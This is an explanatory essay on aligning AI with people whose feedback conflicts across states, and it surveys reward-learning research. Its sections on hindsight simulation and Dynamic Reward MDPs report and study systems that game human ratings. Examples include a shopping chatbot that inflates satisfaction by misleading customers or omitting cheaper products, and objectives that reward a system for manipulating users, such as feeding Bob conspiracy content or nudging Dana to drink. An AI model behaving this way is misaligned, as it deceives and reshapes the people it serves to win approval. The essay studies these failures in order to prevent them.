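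Dana's conflicting ratings could come entirely from her beliefs. Suppose she always thinks that resigning tonight is 4 points better than waiting if she can find another job within a week, and 2 points worse if she can't. If she thinks the probability of finding one is p, the expected advantage of resigning is 4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2. When sober she puts p at 1/6, which gives −1, and after drinking she puts it at 2/3, which gives +2. These are the reward differences behind her ratings, although what she wants has not changed.

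In this case, the developers need to find out how long it takes to get a job in Dana's field, rather than decide which Dana to believe, because resigning is better if the real chance is above 1/3. She could accept this correction herself once she knew the facts, which would meet Sugden's requirement that people acknowledge an error before anyone corrects it. But her ratings would look the same if drink had changed what she wants, so the developers would have to ask her what she expects as well as which reply she prefers.

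### Estimating how far to trust each rating

Some methods estimate only how reliable a piece of feedback is and set beta accordingly, without modeling how errors arise. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tests a direct way to estimate beta. Researchers tell people which reward function to pursue, collect their feedback and fit beta to it. They then use that beta to interpret feedback when they don't know the reward.

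In simulations, fitting beta improved the results for short-sighted people and for people who focus on the most intense part of an experience. It did not help with optimism, because for some strengths of that bias, no combination of beta and reward could describe the behaviour well. In a test with seven volunteers, fitting beta helped when they demonstrated a task with deliberately awkward controls, but mattered less for comparisons, which they already got nearly right.

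A test like this would measure how careful Dana is, but not whether drink has changed her goals. After a few glasses, she might still be able to pick the shorter of two replies when asked. The developers would then give her a high beta and trust her late ratings about her job.

In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) adjust the Bradley-Terry model for how well they expect a rater's feedback to match her true preferences. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting reward models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy. According to Horter and colleagues, this approach estimates reliability from features of the situation, such as how difficult the comparison is, so it also discounts feedback from people who avoid the error.

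### A language model that looks for bias

Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model to judge whether a person's answer reflects a cognitive bias. They illustrate this with the Linda problem, a test by Tversky and Kahneman. People read that Linda studied philosophy and cares about discrimination, then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who makes this mistake should get a low beta, and one who avoids it should get a high beta, even though both answered the same question.

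Let D be the language model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a bias. The formula is:

beta = logistic(k × (theta − D))

Beta is 0.5 when D equals the threshold theta, and falls towards zero as D rises. The number k, which is unrelated to Alice's discounting, sets how sharply beta falls. In their main experiment the researchers used k = 30 and theta = 0.4, so a D of 0.3 gives a beta of 0.95 and a D of 0.5 gives 0.05. At these settings, the formula comes close to keeping some ratings and throwing out the rest.

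Their larger dataset, CogBias, has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. For each question, the researchers took one correct answer and one answer typical of the bias, then built training data in which the biased answer beat the correct one in three of every four comparisons. They fitted a reward model to these comparisons and used it to train a language model, Mistral-7B. They also tried a smaller dataset, BRU, with 205 questions on eight biases.

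| | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the test | 2,900 | 21 |
| Correct before any of this training | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Correct after training with a fixed beta | about 1.8% | 9–10% |
| Correct after training with a variable beta | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Training with a fixed beta made the language model choose the biased answer almost every time, with little difference between beta values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. A shared beta only sets the scale of the rewards, so the answer with more votes still gets the higher reward. If a question has three votes for the biased answer and one for the correct answer, the correct answer gets the higher reward only if its vote has more than three times the beta of each of the others. The variable beta can create that gap only by treating the two answers differently. Accuracy stayed at 9.4% when beta was based only on how likely each BRU question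 was to cause bias, ignoring which answer the person had chosen.

The improvement on CogBias is large, and a second language model, Qwen3-8B, also improved, from 45.8% to 60.0%. The BRU result is much weaker. The gain of about 8 points over the untrained model was not statistically significant with 21 questions, and 49.2% is roughly what guessing between two answers would give.

Success also depended on how well the language model recognised each bias. On CogBias, it identified the more biased answer 82% of the time overall. For the 21 biases where it was right more than 85% of the time, the variable beta raised accuracy by over 80 points compared with a fixed beta. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most one point.

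The experiment was also easier than the problem developers face with real ratings. The researchers created the biased preferences by relabelling answers, so no rater had actually made these mistakes. The questions had right answers, so it was clear which choices to discount. The researchers used questions with known answers to choose k and theta for CogBias. They also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the language model's scores tended to point the wrong way, and reversed those scores. These labels gave the system some privileged information about the bias, although the researchers say it had none.

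Horter and colleagues acknowledge that reinterpreting people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but say in their defence that they do it only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. Such evidence is a good reason to discount a wrong answer to the Linda problem, but no experiment has established whether Dana should leave her job.

### Dana's ratings with a variable beta

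The developers could easily apply the same idea to Dana's ratings by giving a beta of 0.25 to everything she rates after drinking and leaving her sober ratings at 1. The reward difference that best fits all her ratings would fall from +0.05 to about −0.67, so the learned reward would switch to favouring waiting. Because her pooled ratings were almost tied, any beta below about 0.91 for the late ratings would be enough to put waiting ahead.

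They could equally discount her sober ratings, on the theory that fear distorts them, and the fitted difference would then be about +1.19. The table also shows what the trained assistant would do, with the same starting model and penalty as before (lambda = 0.5).

| Ratings with a beta of 0.25 | Fitted difference, A minus B | Trained system gives A |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.05 | 53% |
| Those she gives after drinking | −0.67 | 21% |
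| Those she gives when sober | +1.19 | 92% |
| Those that favour A, in either state | −1.66 | 3% |

The result depends on which state the developers discount, and nothing in the ratings supports discounting one over the other. Dana picks the same reply 88% of the time after drinking, compared with 73% when sober. If the developers took consistency as a sign of reliability, they would put more trust in the ratings she gave after drinking.

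The last row is closest to what Horter and colleagues do, because they score the chosen answer rather than the person's state. If their language model treats any choice of reply A as a sign of present bias, it would also discount the sober ratings that favour A. The fitted difference of −1.66 would then favour waiting more strongly than Dana's sober preference of −1, and the learned reward would partly reflect how the language model rates resigning.

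A low beta can also backfire if the developers have no other ratings to compare. If Dana gave all her ratings after drinking, a beta of 0.25 would raise the fitted difference in reward from +2 to +8. A beta that low assumes her choices are very noisy, so only a large difference in reward can explain why she picks A 88% of the time. Lowering beta to reflect low confidence in her ratings would therefore make the learned reward favour resigning more strongly.

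The developers would have to identify the late ratings before they could discount them. Lindner and El-Assady list measuring and predicting changes in a person's state as an open research question. Even with a perfect record of Dana's drinking, the developers could not tune the method as Horter and colleagues did, because that would require examples in which they already knew whether she should resign. They could ask her which ratings to discount, but her answer might also depend on whether she had been drinking.

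## Deferring to what the person would judge on reflection

Dana's answers deserve more trust at some times than at others, so on this view the reward should follow her reflective preference, the judgement she would reach if informed, calm and given time. The developers could ask her the next morning, once she has slept and checked her bank balance, and they would then need no theory of how drink or fear distorts her choices. Her reflective preference could conflict with her sober ratings or her late ones. When the developers can't ask her under such conditions, they have to predict what she would say.

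### What an informed self would want

*Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* gives the example of Dave, a lonely man who doesn't know what good company a cat can be and has never thought of getting one. If a false belief can stop someone from wanting what would make him better off, so can ignorance. What is good for Dave therefore seems to depend on what he would want if he knew more.

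Writers who hold this view disagree about what conditions that reflection must meet. The economist John Harsanyi contrasted the preferences people show in their behaviour with their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The last condition would exclude most of the ratings Dana gives after drinking, and perhaps those she gives when she is frightened.

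According to Loeb's (1995) summary, the philosopher Richard Brandt considered a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which means roughly as much criticism and correction by facts and logic as possible. Dana's wish to resign tonight would fail this test if it faded whenever she pictured her bank balance. A fear of leaving would also fail if it faded whenever she remembered how quickly her colleagues had found work.

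Peter Railton set out another version in two 1986 essays, later collected in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003). The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes his central thought experiment. In it, an actual person, A, becomes A+ by gaining complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, along with faultless reasoning about means and ends. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want in A's actual circumstances, rather than what A+ now wants for himself.

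Without this step, the improvement would change the facts that the advice has to fit. A fully informed Dana doesn't need a recruiter, because she already knows of every vacancy, but she would want the actual Dana to call one. She might also resign tonight, since she knows exactly what to say in an interview, but want the actual Dana, who interviews badly, to find a job first. An assistant that recommended whatever the fully informed Dana would do herself could therefore give the actual Dana bad advice.

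How much the ideal judge knows also matters. Murphy (1999) notes that Railton requires full information, while Brandt requires only knowledge of established facts. For Dana, full information would include whether she will find another job within a week, but established facts would include only how long people in her field usually take to find one. Railton's standard could favour resigning because it would turn out well, even if the odds tonight were poor.

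Railton's A+ resembles the inner rational agent that Sugden criticised. A defender can reply that A+ is only a device for asking what would change with more knowledge, not a hidden part of anyone's mind. But this reply doesn't explain how A+ would settle questions that facts leave open, such as how much security is worth giving up for more interesting work.

In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), Yonatan Shemmer argues that an informed self such as A+ can't want the actual person to want something that it would be irrational for him to want. What it can recommend therefore depends on what information it could reliably convey to him. An assistant faces much the same limit. If it predicts that Dana would choose to leave if she had years more experience, it can't give her a reason she can assess now.

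Supporters also have to say whether reflection determines what is good for Dana or only helps her discover it. Another blog post, *Ideal Decisions* (2005), asks whether something is in a person's interests because her ideal self would choose it, or her ideal self would choose it because it is in her interests. *On the limits of idealized values* describes the first view, on which a person's idealised attitudes make something valuable for her. If the second view is right, Dana's considered judgement is only evidence of what is good for her, though often the best available, and developers could weigh it against other evidence about how her life is going.

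### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applied a similar idea to a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. In its first example, Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A but his "volition" is for B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

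Under the proposal, such an AI would start from what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together for longer. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open where they diverge. People would also have a say in which of their desires the extrapolation counts.

The clause about the people we wish we were goes beyond correcting factual mistakes. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, the thought of the murder would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, because Fred himself wishes to be a person who does not hate.

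Yudkowsky also introduces three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, and all three are useful for a single person such as Dana:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. If she would agree to wait as soon as someone reminded her about her savings, the distance is short.
- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. If a week's thought could lead her either way, the spread is wide.
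- Muddle is inconsistency in what she wants. If she would resent staying and also resent having left, her volition is muddled.

Yudkowsky recommends that people helping their friends stay at short distance, because our predictions of others are unreliable and we are too ready to interfere in their lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should defer to him. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligent AI needs different precautions, but his rule for friends fits a chat assistant better, because the assistant can easily misjudge someone and can ask her whether it has.

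He also suggests that a predicted regret should count more as a reason to hold back than as a reason to push someone towards a particular future, though he is unsure whether this rule belongs in the starting design. Under this rule, a modest chance that Dana would regret resigning could be enough for the assistant not to urge her to resign, but it would need stronger evidence to urge her to stay in the job for good.

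### Whether reflection leads to one answer

Rosati (1995) explains that full information is attractive because someone who knew what each of her possible lives would be like could rank them, even lives that seem too different to compare. The philosophers Rosati and David Sobel are the best-known critics of this claim. They question whether any one self could hold and compare all the relevant experiences.

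Suppose that Dana could stay and grow to love a quiet, secure life, or leave and grow to love her independence. To know what living the quiet life is like, she would need to feel its contentment, which may depend on never having missed the alternative. If she samples the independent life first, the quiet one may feel confining. She could forget each life before trying the next, but she would still have to remember both at the end to compare them, and her ranking might depend on her temperament.

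This is a serious objection to using full information to define a person's good. It matters less to the developers, who need to know only whether reply A or reply B is better on a particular evening, not how to rank Dana's possible lives. A few facts about money and vacancies may settle which reply is better. The objection matters again when the facts are clear and the choice depends on what kind of life she wants.

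The result can also depend on the order in which a person considers things. Suppose Dana starts undecided, with a reward difference of 0, and hears about two former colleagues. One resigned and thrived, which adds 2 to the case for A. The other resigned and ran out of money, which subtracts 2. But she gives only half weight to a story that goes against the way she is leaning when she hears it.

The order in which she hears the same two stories changes how often she picks A. If she hears the happy story first, she moves to +2 and then back to +1, and ends up picking A 73% of the time. If she hears it second, she moves to −2 and then to −1, and ends up picking A 27% of the time.

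*Alignment*, an online discussion of a one-person version of Yudkowsky's idea, collects several objections of this kind. One is that a person's mood on hearing an argument can influence whether she comes to trust it, so passing states could affect the outcome of the reflection meant to correct for them. Another is that there is no standard way to make a human more intelligent or better informed, so whoever builds the extrapolation has to choose one.

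Participants in the same discussion offer two replies. The first is that a moderate amount of extra thought and information might move a person in a fairly consistent direction, even if unlimited thought has no single end point, so a designer could stop early. The second is that if reflection leads to several different results, each may still be far better than the starting point. Both replies are plausible, but neither helps with Dana if the results disagree about whether she should resign. The developers could then let her reflect several times in different orders and treat the disagreement as spread, which is a reason for the assistant not to push her either way.

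Designers' values also enter through the choice of conditions. *On the limits of idealized values* lists traits that an idealisation might give a person, including willpower, dispassion, empathy and consistency. By choosing dispassion, the developers discount Dana's late ratings before she has reflected on anything. If they had chosen courage, they would have discounted her sober ones instead. Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers' choices will greatly affect the result, and that leaving decisions to humanity is itself a decision. His remedy is to rewrite the procedure according to the extrapolated wishes, but the first version still determines whose wishes guide the rewriting.

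The developers can reduce this problem by choosing conditions that Dana would accept in every state. Even after a few drinks, she would probably agree that knowing her bank balance can't make her judgement worse. But she might well reject the condition that she has to be calm to judge well, because she may think calm has kept her in the job.

### Showing people the consequences

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) approximates one part of reflection, which is knowing how things turned out. In ordinary RLHF, someone who rates advice immediately must guess its consequences, and her guess depends partly on what the chatbot has just told her. The chatbot can therefore get a higher rating by making her too optimistic.

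Their main test uses a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and would usually like to pay as little as possible. The chatbot can see the details of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. RLHS then collects feedback as follows:

1. The customer talks to the chatbots of two different shops.
2. In each shop, she buys one of the products or leaves with nothing.
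3. A simulator works out what happens next, for instance that the television she bought is not 8K.
4. After seeing both outcomes, she says which shop served her better.
5. The developers train the chatbot on these comparisons, using either a reward model or DPO.

In the third step, the simulator's input must include what the customer bought, but the developers can leave out the chatbot's sales talk. This prevents the sales talk from swaying the simulator's prediction and raising the chatbot's score, though the simulator may still predict some outcomes wrongly. Liang and colleagues tested "partial" hindsight, in which the customer learns only limited information about the outcome, and "oracle" hindsight, in which she learns everything.

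Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, simulated the customers in the training data. It predicted the outcomes and chose between the shops, producing 11,000 comparisons for each kind of task. Buying nothing had a true utility of 0, and buying a product without the required feature had a true utility of −1. For a suitable product, true utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scored 1.

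With immediate feedback, a small model's average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. With partial hindsight, the rating was lower, at 0.41, but true utility was 0.18. Hindsight still worked, with a utility of 0.12, when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately. Training on shopping also affected other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, a second model averaged 44% before this training, 43% after it with immediate feedback and 50% after it with hindsight.

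The researchers then tested two chatbots on 200 people in the United States, using ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used the one trained with partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers kept or returned the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

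| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People at first gave the two chatbots nearly the same ratings, although one of them left its users much worse off. For that chatbot, the first ratings had no significant correlation with true utility. This is good evidence that a person's immediate rating can differ from what she will think a few minutes later, once she knows the facts.

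The study is less informative about reflection in general. The researchers assigned each requirement, so participants did not have to work out what they wanted, and the typical participant finished in about five minutes. People tested the chatbots, but a simulated customer supplied the training feedback. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten training scenarios, and the simulated customer agreed with the majority on all ten. That supports using it for shopping, where outcomes are easy to judge, but not for career choices.

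The chatbot could also exploit what partial hindsight left out. In one case, it recommended a dishwasher that met the customer's requirement but didn't mention a cheaper one that also met it. She had no reason to complain, because the simulation told her only about the product she had bought. The learned reward can therefore fail to account for anything the simulation omits.

Hindsight would help Dana most if drinking changes only her beliefs about how soon she would find another job. Once the developers show her an outcome, she no longer has to guess, so her sober and late ratings should agree.

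But fitting one reward to these ratings can still give the wrong answer. Suppose the real chance of finding a job in a week is 40%. With the earlier values for resigning, +4 if she finds one and −2 if she doesn't, resigning is better than waiting by an average of 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 points. With her beta at 1, she picks resigning 98% of the time when the simulation shows her finding a job, and 12% of the time when it shows her not finding one. Overall she picks resigning 46% of the time, which gives a fitted difference of about −0.14 and favours waiting. The learned reward favours resigning only when the chance of finding a job exceeds 44%, though resigning is already better above 33%.

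The flattening of the logistic curve again causes this error. The developers could avoid it by first fitting a reward to each outcome and then averaging those rewards, weighted by the probability of each outcome. They would still need good estimates of those probabilities.

If drinking changes what Dana wants, hindsight won't make her drunk and sober ratings agree. She might look at a future in which she is short of money but free of her boss and call it a disaster when sober in the morning, but worth it when drunk at midnight. The simulation gives her better information, but it doesn't calm her or give her more time.

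### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) approximate a different part of reflection, the way people's values improve as they learn. In their method, moral graph elicitation, people judge which of two values is wiser in a given situation. Each comparison concerns one possible improvement, so nobody has to imagine a perfectly informed self.

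They use "value" narrowly, to mean a set of things a person attends to when making a choice because she thinks that attending to them is part of living well. If she is choosing a restaurant to meet an old friend, whether it is open matters only as a means to an end, but whether it is intimate enough for a real conversation reflects something she values.

One value is wiser than another in a situation if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The wiser value may make clear what was important about the other one, or balance it against something else that matters. For example, a parent might move from "make him obey" to "help him see why this matters", and feel that the new aim includes whatever was worth keeping in the old one. (The example is invented.)

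Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people, chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. They came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The process had three steps:

1. GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If someone replied with a slogan, it asked what good thing lay behind it, or about a choice that he had made himself. It then wrote a short "values card", which the participant could edit.
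2. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three and said whether the person in the story had become wiser, answering yes, no or not sure.
3. Where a majority saw a gain in wisdom, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The arrows together form the moral graph.

The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, to choose the best value for a situation. PageRank gives more weight to arrows from values that many other arrows point to. If one participant judges A wiser than B and another judges D wiser than A, then D gets some credit from both judgements. An ordinary vote would not count the first judgement towards D.

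The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle (a loop in which each value counts as wiser than the one before), so people's judgements were largely consistent. About 89% of participants thought their own value ended up in a fair position, including people whose value others had judged less wise.

The method may also give weight to relevant experience without anyone choosing experts beforehand. Participants who had had an abortion or considered one most often expressed a value the researchers call "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the ranking as more people's judgements came in, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This result is encouraging but not proof, since it concerns one value on one question.

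The main weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. The agreement they found may therefore partly reflect how well GPT-4 writes. Telling some participants the same story in reverse would be a good test, because if the change is a real gain in wisdom, the reversed story should be less convincing.

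The researchers also left training a model on the graph to later work, so the trial doesn't show whether a chatbot that followed the graph would give better advice. They see an advantage over Yudkowsky's proposal because people can inspect the graph and trace each value to the participants who supported it. The designers' values still affect the result, for example through the definition of wisdom, but they are easy to find.

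For Dana, the graph might contain a situation like "when someone wants to make a big decision while upset". People might judge that helping her work out what she wants is wiser than cheering her on or calming her down. That would be useful guidance for an assistant, but it comes from other people's reflection. Their views carry some authority on how an assistant should treat people in distress, but much less on whether Dana should keep her job.

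### Dana the next morning

In the version where Dana has three weeks' savings and forgets this when she drinks, she would say, if reminded the next morning, that the assistant should have told her to wait. Her considered judgement agrees with her sober ratings, and she needs little reflection to reach it, because she would accept the correction as soon as she heard the reason.

If Dana has wanted to leave for two years and can afford to, she could reach the opposite conclusion. Looking back, she might decide that drinking had let her express a settled wish and that fear had distorted her sober ratings. Deferring to her judgement on reflection would then favour the late ratings, even though she was less able to think clearly when she gave them. Her sober ratings were not necessarily reflective, since she may have given many of them quickly, on a lunch break, with her manager nearby.

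She might also reject part of both replies. Reply A recommends leaving tonight, and on reflection she may want to leave, but not tonight. Comparing A with B could never reveal this, since both may be worse than a reply that helps her plan her exit over the next two months. To use her reflection well, the developers have to let her say what is wrong with the replies they gave her.

Considered ratings take time to collect, but the developers may not need many. Suppose that on reflection she favours waiting 73% of the time, as she does when sober. If 20 such ratings were independent, the chance that most of them favoured A instead would be below 1%. But she would remember her earlier answers, so 20 considered ratings would be weaker evidence than 20 independent ones. The developers should therefore spread them over several weeks and moods.

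A harder problem arises when Dana writes to the trained assistant at midnight. It predicts that she would want to wait and reminds her of her savings, but she replies that she has thought about that and still wants to resign. By Yudkowsky's rule for friends, her answer should settle the matter. But the rule depends on Fred being fit to weigh the argument he rejects, and Dana may not be after several drinks.

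## Giving each state its own reward and deciding between them

When Dana hears the reminder at midnight and still wants to resign, predicting what a calmer Dana would say only gives the assistant another judgement to choose from. A fourth view holds that no cognitive state has authority over the others by default, so developers should learn a separate reward for each state and adopt an explicit rule for deciding between them. Dana would have two reward differences, −1 when sober and +2 after drinking, instead of one pooled value.

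The main argument for this view is that any method with a single reward has to settle the conflict. Pooling does this by counting ratings, and a bias model does it by classing some ratings as likely errors. If the developers state the rule separately, Dana can read it and object to it, and the developers can work out what a system trained under it would do to her. This matters because an assistant she talks to every evening can change the state she judges it from.

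### Dynamic Reward MDPs

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the view a formal version. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, which has one reward function. Their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the cognitive states the person can be in
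- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ when the system takes action a
- R_θ, a reward function for each cognitive state θ

The transition function T models changes in the person as well as the world, so the system's actions can change her. Each reward function can score any step, including steps taken while she is in another state. Sober Dana can therefore have a view about what the assistant should tell her after she has been drinking.

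Carroll and colleagues define R_θ informally as whatever a good reward-learning method would produce from the person's feedback in state θ, so it includes the effects of the person's biases and mistaken beliefs. They think a change in belief alone should not usually count as a change in reward, but they doubt developers can fully separate the two. Dana's two rewards may therefore reflect different beliefs about the job market rather than different wants.

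To learn such a model, developers would group people by cognitive state and fit a reward function to each group's feedback. They would then use records of past interactions to estimate how people move between states. They would need to observe the states and assume that people in the same state share a reward function. Two people who have each had four drinks may want very different things, so it would be safer to fit both of Dana's rewards to her own ratings.

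A DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is optimal under every reachable cognitive state's reward function. The developers then have to decide which state has authority. They can avoid that decision if one policy is optimal for every state.

Carroll and colleagues argue that developers still have to choose a rule for deciding between the rewards of Dana's different states, even if they use an ordinary MDP that treats her cognitive state as part of the world and has one reward function that depends on it. On one reading, this MDP scores each step by the state she is in at that step, which is only one possible rule. On the other, it leaves the rule open. Carroll and colleagues also prove that once developers have chosen a rule, they can always convert the problem into an ordinary MDP, but the conversion doesn't help them choose.

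### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, or remains one. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. His reward for each step depends on which Bob is judging:

| Who judges | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | +10 | −100 |
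| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this content, even if he later comes to want it. Bob the conspiracy theorist wants the system always to show it, even if he later stops wanting it. No policy is best by both judgements, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

Most people would probably side with natural Bob, but the numbers alone don't justify that choice. Carroll and colleagues show this with a different story that has the same mathematics. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and feels energised, she scores it at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

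Many people would be more sympathetic to the changed state in Diana's case, though nudging her against her wishes could still be paternalistic. A rule based only on the rewards and transitions has to treat Bob and Diana alike, so if the right answers differ, it gets one of them wrong. The relevant difference might be that the content misleads Bob while exercise doesn't mislead Diana, but the model doesn't represent this.

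### Eight objectives

To train a system, developers have to turn their rule into an objective, a score for the whole course of an interaction. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Case for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Rewards moving her into states that are easier to please |
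| Final reward | The person at the end | People often judge better in retrospect | Rewards any change that ends in approval |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Changing her later cannot change the standard | Can lock her in, or make her miserable for the sake of an old goal |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Lets her develop without letting the system set the standard | Cannot aim for anything better than her natural course, and can still reward influence |
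| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if the system leaves the course of her states unchanged | Rules out influence by definition | Rules out helpful influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to change her | Can still reward immediate influence, and makes the system less capable |
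| Privileged reward | One state that the designers choose | If one state is right, the system should follow it | Requires the disputed choice, and can still change her away from that state |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable state | No state judges the system to be worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Coherent extrapolated volition and correcting for biases, both covered in earlier sections, are forms of privileged reward. They are therefore compatible with the DR-MDP, which makes explicit whose reward each approach uses to judge outcomes.

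Final reward leaves the most room for manipulation. Even over a single step, it favours showing Bob the content, because he gives that +100 afterwards, compared with +10 if the system had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF for language models resembles this objective, because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. A language model can then get higher ratings by flattering raters or hiding information from them. Carroll and colleagues also compare RLHF to myopic reward. Both comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, so the table is more useful for identifying possible incentives than for predicting what a particular chatbot will do.

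### Why present judgements reward changing the person

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a system's policy with one of constant inaction. The system influences a person if its policy changes the probabilities of the cognitive states she passes through. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. Influence counts under this definition even if it is a side effect.

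Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time roughly follow real-time reward, since users click according to how they feel at the moment. Showing Bob conspiracy content for two steps scores −100 + 100 = 0, while inaction scores 20. Over three steps, showing the content scores 100 and inaction scores 30. The first step of showing it scores 110 points less than inaction, but each later step scores 90 more.

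The researchers prove a more general result for a person who has two reward functions and cannot return to the first once the system has moved her to the second. The result assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, real-time reward favours the change whenever the horizon (the number of steps the objective takes into account) is long enough. This is because the system gives up reward only once to change her, but can keep collecting the gain.

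The same incentive could arise with Dana. Suppose reply B scores 0 in both states, while reply A scores −1 when she is sober and +2 after she has been drinking. On a sober evening, the assistant could suggest a glass of wine. If she scores that suggestion at −1 and then, after drinking, scores A at +2, the total is +1. Telling her twice to wait would total 0, so real-time reward would favour getting her to drink.

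A shorter horizon could remove this incentive but might create others. Clickbait gets an immediate click but erodes a user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead may choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. But a longer horizon can let a system find strategies that take many steps, such as encouraging addictive use. In one of the paper's constructed examples, influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Changing the horizon therefore cannot guarantee that it removes the incentive to influence people.

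### How initial judgements lock people in

Initial reward seems to solve this problem, because the system can't change the standard by changing the person. It works for Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his reward, the system keeps showing him the content, and if he recovered, it would make him a conspiracy theorist again. Retraining might not help, because the system has kept Bob in that state and he could again say that he wants to stay in it.

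Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a reward from Charlie while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Early judgements can therefore cause problems even when they were sincere and unmanipulated.

Following someone's initial judgement can also turn him into someone who rejects it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but if his AI assistant persuades him to become one, he will hate it. Initial reward still favours persuading him and then keeping him a poet, even though he would score each later step at −10. Natural shifts reward does the same, because without the assistant Derek would have kept his ambition.

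A cooking game shows how following present judgements and following initial ones can fail in opposite ways. A human player cares about the score but also has a preference between delivering onions and plates, and doing either task makes her like it more. Each dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes onions has more chances to be satisfied. If she starts out liking only plates, real-time reward gives her robot partner a reason to block the plates until she learns to like onions, while initial reward gives it a reason to keep her away from onions so that she doesn't learn to like them.

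### The cautious rule

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, gives every cognitive state a veto. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if, for every reachable state θ:

expected total of R_θ under the policy ≥ expected total of R_θ under inaction

Among the policies that pass, the developers choose one that they can't improve by the standards of one state without making it worse by the standards of another. This rule permits influence if the person approves of it in every state. For example, the trainer could gently remind Diana to stretch if she welcomed the reminder both when tired and when energised.

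It also avoids a problem with adding up rewards from different states. It compares each state's score for a policy only with that same state's score for inaction, so the developers don't need to know whether 10 points mean as much to natural Bob as to Bob the conspiracy theorist.

However, if inaction is the only best policy under any reachable state's reward, the rule permits nothing else. This is true of natural Bob's reward, so the system can't show him the content. It is also true of tired Diana's, so the trainer can never give her the nudges she would later be glad of. Adding another state can only make the test harder to pass.

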